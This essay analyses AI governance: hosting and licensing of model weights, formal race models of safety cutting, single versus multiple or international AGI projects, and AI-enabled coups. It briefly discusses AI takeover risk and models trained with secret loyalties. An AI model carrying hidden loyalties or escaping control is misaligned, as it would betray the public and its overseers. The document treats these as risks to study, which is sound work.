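A second host, a licensee that can continue development and a separately trained model protect against different things.

| Danger | Second host of the same model | Licensee that can develop it further | Separately trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator's machines fail | Reduced | Reduced, if the licensee also hosts | Reduced, if customers can switch |
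| The developer collapses | Existing version keeps running | Someone can also repair and replace it | Customers have an alternative |
| A government bans the model | No help | Little help | Reduced |
| The model has a serious fault | Little help | Perhaps a better chance of finding and fixing it | Reduced, unless both share the fault |
| Someone must recall the model | Harder | Harder still, because of adapted versions | Easier, because customers can do without it |

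The Pentagon's seven months show why the last entry matters. If the Pentagon had needed to remove Claude because the model was dangerous, it would have had to choose between running it for months and switching it off during military operations. With another model already installed, it could have switched Claude off much sooner. But a separately trained model usually comes from another developer, which makes its own decisions about what to release. An ordinary hosting deal does not create such a model.

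On these counts, a second host probably increases catastrophic risk slightly. It mainly prevents interruptions, which are rarely catastrophic, and it adds a copy that a recall could miss. The increase is small if the host can withdraw a model within hours and has agreed to do so.

The best safety argument for a second deployer is that the original developer might collapse. Its creditors might then sell the weights to the highest bidder, and the people who monitored the model for misuse might leave. A capable successor, chosen in advance, would be much safer. But the successor would not need to run the model in the meantime. Software companies often put their source code in escrow, which means a third party holds it and releases it to customers only if the company fails. A developer could do the same with its weights and safety methods. Someone would still have to guard the extra copy, but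 there would be no second deployer until one was needed.

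## Whether fewer frontier developers would be safer

Some people think the world would be safer if fewer organisations built frontier models, or only one did. Others fear what a single organisation could do with that much power. Both sides argue mainly about the number of developers. A licence can add a deployer without changing that number, so only some of their arguments apply to sharing.

### A mathematical model of racing

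Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Only the winner's AI matters. The model has four main ingredients:

- *Capability* is a team's skill, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *Safety* (*s*) runs from 0, no precautions, to 1, complete precautions. Each team chooses its own level. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
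- *Enmity* (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing. Success is worth 1 to a team, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The *number of teams* is *n*.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The team's AI also becomes more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The team keeps cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or takes full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

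With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it worries less about the dangers of its own AI and lowers its safety level to 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two cases.

| Conditions | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
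|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting corners helps a lot; bitter rivals (μ = 1, *e* = 1) | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Skill matters more; milder rivalry (μ = 5, *e* = 0.5) | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| | Its own capability | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| | Everyone's capability | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close behind, and a close runner-up is more likely with more teams. Teams are always at least as safe when they know no one's capability, including their own, as when they know their own or everyone's.

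Each extra team also adds less risk than the one before. In the simplest case, with μ and *e* equal to 1 and no information, a second team adds 50 percentage points of risk, a third adds 17 and a seventh adds only 2. The second adds so much because a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on safety. The model therefore assigns no risk to a single project, which is its greatest weakness as a guide to policy, since a lone project could still build something dangerous through incompetence or impatience. The model is still a good argument that rivalry adds danger.

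Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams where possible. They also suggest sharing technologies or discoveries to reduce enmity, which is a point in favour of licences.

### Later models and experiments

The highest score always wins in that race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so the weaker of two states sometimes wins. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also qualify the warning about information, because states take more risks when they learn they are close in capability but fewer when they learn they are far apart. It is therefore safer for both states' capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own, unless the race is very decisive.

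Their example of the danger of private knowledge is the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles in a hurry. In 1961, when the United States had 40 of these missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both take less care. In the simplest two-team case above, the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent if the winner's and loser's safety count equally. This result bears most directly on extra deployers, because companies that can each release a powerful model are in a similar position, even if one trained the model and the other licensed it.

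Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why labs race. Arriving earlier makes a lab more likely to win commercial leadership, and each lab ignores most of the danger it creates because that danger also falls on others. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen in the labs' joint interest, lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1 per cent.

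The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced that speed. The calculation therefore shows how much a common rule could achieve if labs race that hard, but it is not evidence that they do. In the model, adding labs makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each lab adds danger of its own, the labs may put less into research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

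Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if every lab published its discoveries immediately, because no lab could then get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals. A private licence shares even less. Two partners that share all their methods cannot get ahead of each other, but both still have reason to race everyone else.

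A licence can also bring a trailing company closer to the frontier, and the evidence on whether that improves safety is mixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind in a game chose the unsafe option more often, which suggests that helping trailing companies catch up could make them more careful. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies which bring competitors closer together can start a race to the bottom if developers can move much faster by cutting safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

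Experiments provide little evidence about how the number of competitors affects safety. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play a race with two to five players. A safe move advanced a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves made the winner more likely to lose everything. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some of the models also had trouble keeping track of the game, so the results are weak evidence about companies.

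*The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without perfect monitoring, because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

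Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI resembled this bargain. Microsoft received OpenAI's technology and accepted limits on building its own frontier models. The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own while keeping its licence, and Microsoft has since trained much larger models. This suggests that sharing reduces the number of frontier developers only if the deal limits the partner's own development.

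### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts to build AGI or shut down all but the leading one. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and a government could instead use regulation to restrain several companies. Competition can also encourage safety, since companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

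The effect of centralising on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips could increase the American lead, which would give the United States more time to pause at a dangerous point. But China might centralise too, a government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and it would be politically hard to stop a project created to beat China.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more help from the government in securing them. It would also be a more attractive target, and attackers might start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is more likely to keep weights from weaker attackers than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

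Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best models. It would also work closely with the government, merging two centres of power. A small group could use its exclusive access to the strongest AI to seize control, or secretly train the AI to favour its own interests.

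They conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. That guess depends on their view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent, and that governments could both regulate racing and secure several projects. Two years later, such regulation looks less likely. The White House accord of September 2026 creates no legal duties and, as Gan points out, sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

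### Objections to the verdict

Readers who commented on the note disputed almost every step. One thought it had missed the most important effect, that centralising would greatly slow progress, and blamed centralisation for decades of slow progress in fusion energy. Another thought a lack of suitable materials was the more likely cause. Hadshar and Davidson had treated bureaucracy as a threat to the American lead. One of them accepted that people who want more time for safety work could see it as an advantage, but did not favour a slowdown that simply made everyone less competent.

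Another reader argued that several projects could never be as secure as one, because the weakest would determine the security of them all and more people could leak secrets. Hadshar replied that each project needs only to be secure enough. She expected the US government to be able to provide SL4 security, and maybe SL5, for two to five projects. She added that one project could have more people to monitor than several. For example, three labs with 100 employees each might become a single project of 1,000 if the government invested heavily. Another commenter thought the fair comparison was between projects with the same total resources, in which case a single project would have less to defend.

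That commenter is right about projects of equal size, but a government that centralised AI to beat China would probably expand the project. Hadshar's hope for SL5 security seems optimistic, given RAND's doubts and the lack of public evidence that any host has achieved it. Even one project would be hard to secure against the strongest states, though a government could plausibly protect several from weaker attackers.

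The most important objection was that the verdict depends on a low risk of AI takeover, since it hardly matters who owns an AI that nobody can control. Hadshar answered that centralising could still make things worse by intensifying the race with China. She also thought that several projects would give humanity more attempts at building a safe AI, and that a misaligned system would be less dangerous alongside powerful aligned ones.

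Having more frontier developers makes the world safer only if aligned systems can contain misaligned ones. Suppose each project has an independent 10 per cent chance of building a misaligned system. If one aligned system is enough to protect everyone, going from one project to three cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, because all three would have to fail. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the same change raises the risk to 27 per cent. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

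### An international project

A government could also share control of a single project with other countries. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favours this over development by private companies, a purely American project or one led by the United Nations. He bases the proposal on Intelsat, an international organisation set up to run communications satellites.

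The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but could not pass them alone.

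The plan also includes physical limits on American power. Half the computing would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders could switch off the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the weights, and nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Sharing weights this way would make a model harder to deploy, whereas a commercial licence makes it easier.

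A monopoly could let its owners slow down at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months. It would also create bureaucracy and a new concentration of power. MacAskill has since become "more hesitant", according to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for taking development away from private companies.

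### Coups, secrecy and resilience

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, develops the worry about power. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could replace those soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup: leaders could deploy AI that is openly loyal to them, developers could give AI secret loyalties, or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities that help with a coup. A single project makes exclusive access more likely, but having several developers would not prevent a coup if one of them was far ahead.

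Secrecy would make such a plan easier. Kokotajlo, in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), argued that a secret project would have too few experts to notice that its AI was misaligned, and would give its insiders too much power. This counts against a closed national project, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is itself likely to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

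In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against keeping AI in few hands, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that still work when many people have AI, such as better protection for computer systems. Open-weight models support their point about enforcement, since anyone can already download a model roughly half a year behind the frontier. Their argument is weaker for dangers that defenders need years to prepare for, because half a year's delay is then too valuable to give up lightly.

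### Which arguments apply to licences

The argument about racing between developers partly applies to licensing. If a licence doesn't change the number of developers, it doesn't change *n* in the race model. But a partner can also race to deploy a model, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot. A licence that lets the partner release models on its own authority adds a competitor in deployment, while a plain hosting contract does not.

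The argument about racing with China hardly applies to licensing Claude to another American company, because this would not merge American research efforts or pool chips for training. Such licensing would affect the American lead mainly by changing the risk of theft.

Security is the one argument that applies fully, and it may matter more for licences than for developers. The risk of theft depends on where the weights are held, regardless of who trained them. If each site has an independent 2 per cent chance of theft each year, two developers with one site each face a combined annual risk of about 4 per cent, while one developer with weights at four hosts faces almost 8 per cent. A government that merged its developers to improve security, and then licensed the resulting models widely, could increase the risk of theft.

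The argument against concentrated power applies partly to licensing, depending on how the power might be abused. A second deployer ends exclusive access to a model if it can act independently and gets the model as early as the developer does. Most partners receive only finished products, so the developer keeps exclusive access to its best unreleased model. Licensing protects even less against secret loyalties, because every copy of the weights would contain any that were in the original. A partner with the weights could look for them, but a separately trained model would be a better safeguard because it would probably not share them.

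A licence also reduces secrecy a little, because the partner's engineers learn what the model can do, though they usually can't tell the public. It makes society somewhat more resilient by giving more defenders access, but they all then rely on the same model and are exposed to the same faults. Having several developers would reduce secrecy and improve resilience more than a licence does.

A licence brings most of the security risks of an extra developer, but fewer of the benefits. Whether it also increases racing between developers depends on its terms.

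### One trainer and many licensees

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project intended to combine the safety of a single developer with the openness of a competitive market. The project could only pre-train models and test their safety, and would have to share access to nearly the best models with private companies. In a fuller version, the project would also do the further training it needs for research and safety tests. More than five companies would then fine-tune the models, build products, sell access and check the safety of each use. The project could not sell products, lobby politicians or use its AI to influence public opinion.

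This would end the race in pre-training, but the companies would still compete to improve each model through later training. If frontier models behave like the open-weight models Ivanov compared, roughly half of the progress would still come from competing companies under the proposal.

This competition might improve everyday safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells an AI model to several competing firms. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an accident raises a firm's costs and helps its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because the firms get part of the benefit of its investment. But the paper covers harms such as toxic answers and bad advice, and excludes catastrophes. A firm cannot recover from a catastrophe by improving its product, and most of the victims would not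 be its customers. The central project would therefore have to prevent catastrophes itself, and a public body would need a reason other than profit to do this well.

The design also needs the companies to have enough access to compete but not enough to be dangerous. If each held the weights, there would be more than five new places to steal them from. Each could also fine-tune away the safeguards and release the result, so the unilateralist's curse would apply. The project could avoid much of this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting the companies fine-tune and use them remotely. But then it could cut off any company it disliked, so the companies would be a much weaker check on its power.

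Another difficulty is that licensing under this proposal would let others use the central project's current models but not build future ones, because the project would keep its research agents. These would include the AI systems best able to build better AI, and so the abilities that matter most to a group trying to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough. They also point out that policy limits are easier to reverse than those imposed by competition, which a company has to respect to survive.

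They also suggest a use of licensing that needs no central project. To stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead, a government could require it to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves 2.8 to 10 times a year, a tenfold gap is about seven to ten months of progress.

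Open-weight models already trail the frontier by only about half a year, so this rule would change little today. It would matter if companies stopped publishing good open-weight models or one developer pulled far ahead. The danger of exclusive access would be greatest then, so it makes sense to prepare the rule in advance. The rule would also force the leader to hand over weights whether or not its competitors could protect them, so it would need an exception for models too dangerous to spread.

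### Licences to companies that own part of the developer

Today's arrangements are quite different from one trainer with many independent licensees. The main partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supply chips to the developers whose models they sell, and each owns a stake in at least one of those developers. They also compete with them. Google is already a frontier developer, and Microsoft may soon be one.

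This does disperse power in one way, because a developer that rents its chips cannot act entirely alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, considers how the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. They think this is less likely if the project has to rely on outsiders while its AI is rapidly improving. Amazon could in principle refuse to host an Anthropic training run that it thought was part of a plan to seize power, whereas Google's own AI project has no comparable outside host.

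Ownership can also reduce the pressure to race, since a company that owns part of a rival gains something when the rival wins. In the simplest model of a two-team race, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.7 reduces the risk of disaster from 50 to 29 per cent. Real stakes are less symmetrical, since OpenAI does not own a share of Microsoft comparable to Microsoft's share of OpenAI. Still, a partner is probably less willing to cut corners to beat a company it partly owns.

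But the same stake gives the partner a reason to overlook misconduct. Suppose, for illustration, that an independent company would expose a developer's abuse of power 50 per cent of the time, and a part-owner only 20 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody exposes the abuse would then be 50 per cent with one independent company and 51 per cent with three part-owners, so the three would be no better a check than the one.

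Each licence also strengthens the partners by bringing them customers and income. A new developer would probably have to rent chips from one of these partners and sell through its catalogue. Most partners have no publicly known right to release a model without the developer's consent, so four developers still decide which frontier models exist.

These licences probably entrench power more than they disperse it. They let more companies run frontier models, but those companies were already among the most powerful in the industry. Licences to firms without a stake in the developer would disperse power more, especially if those firms could examine new models early and publish what they found. They could examine the models on the developer's own machines, without receiving a copy of the weights.
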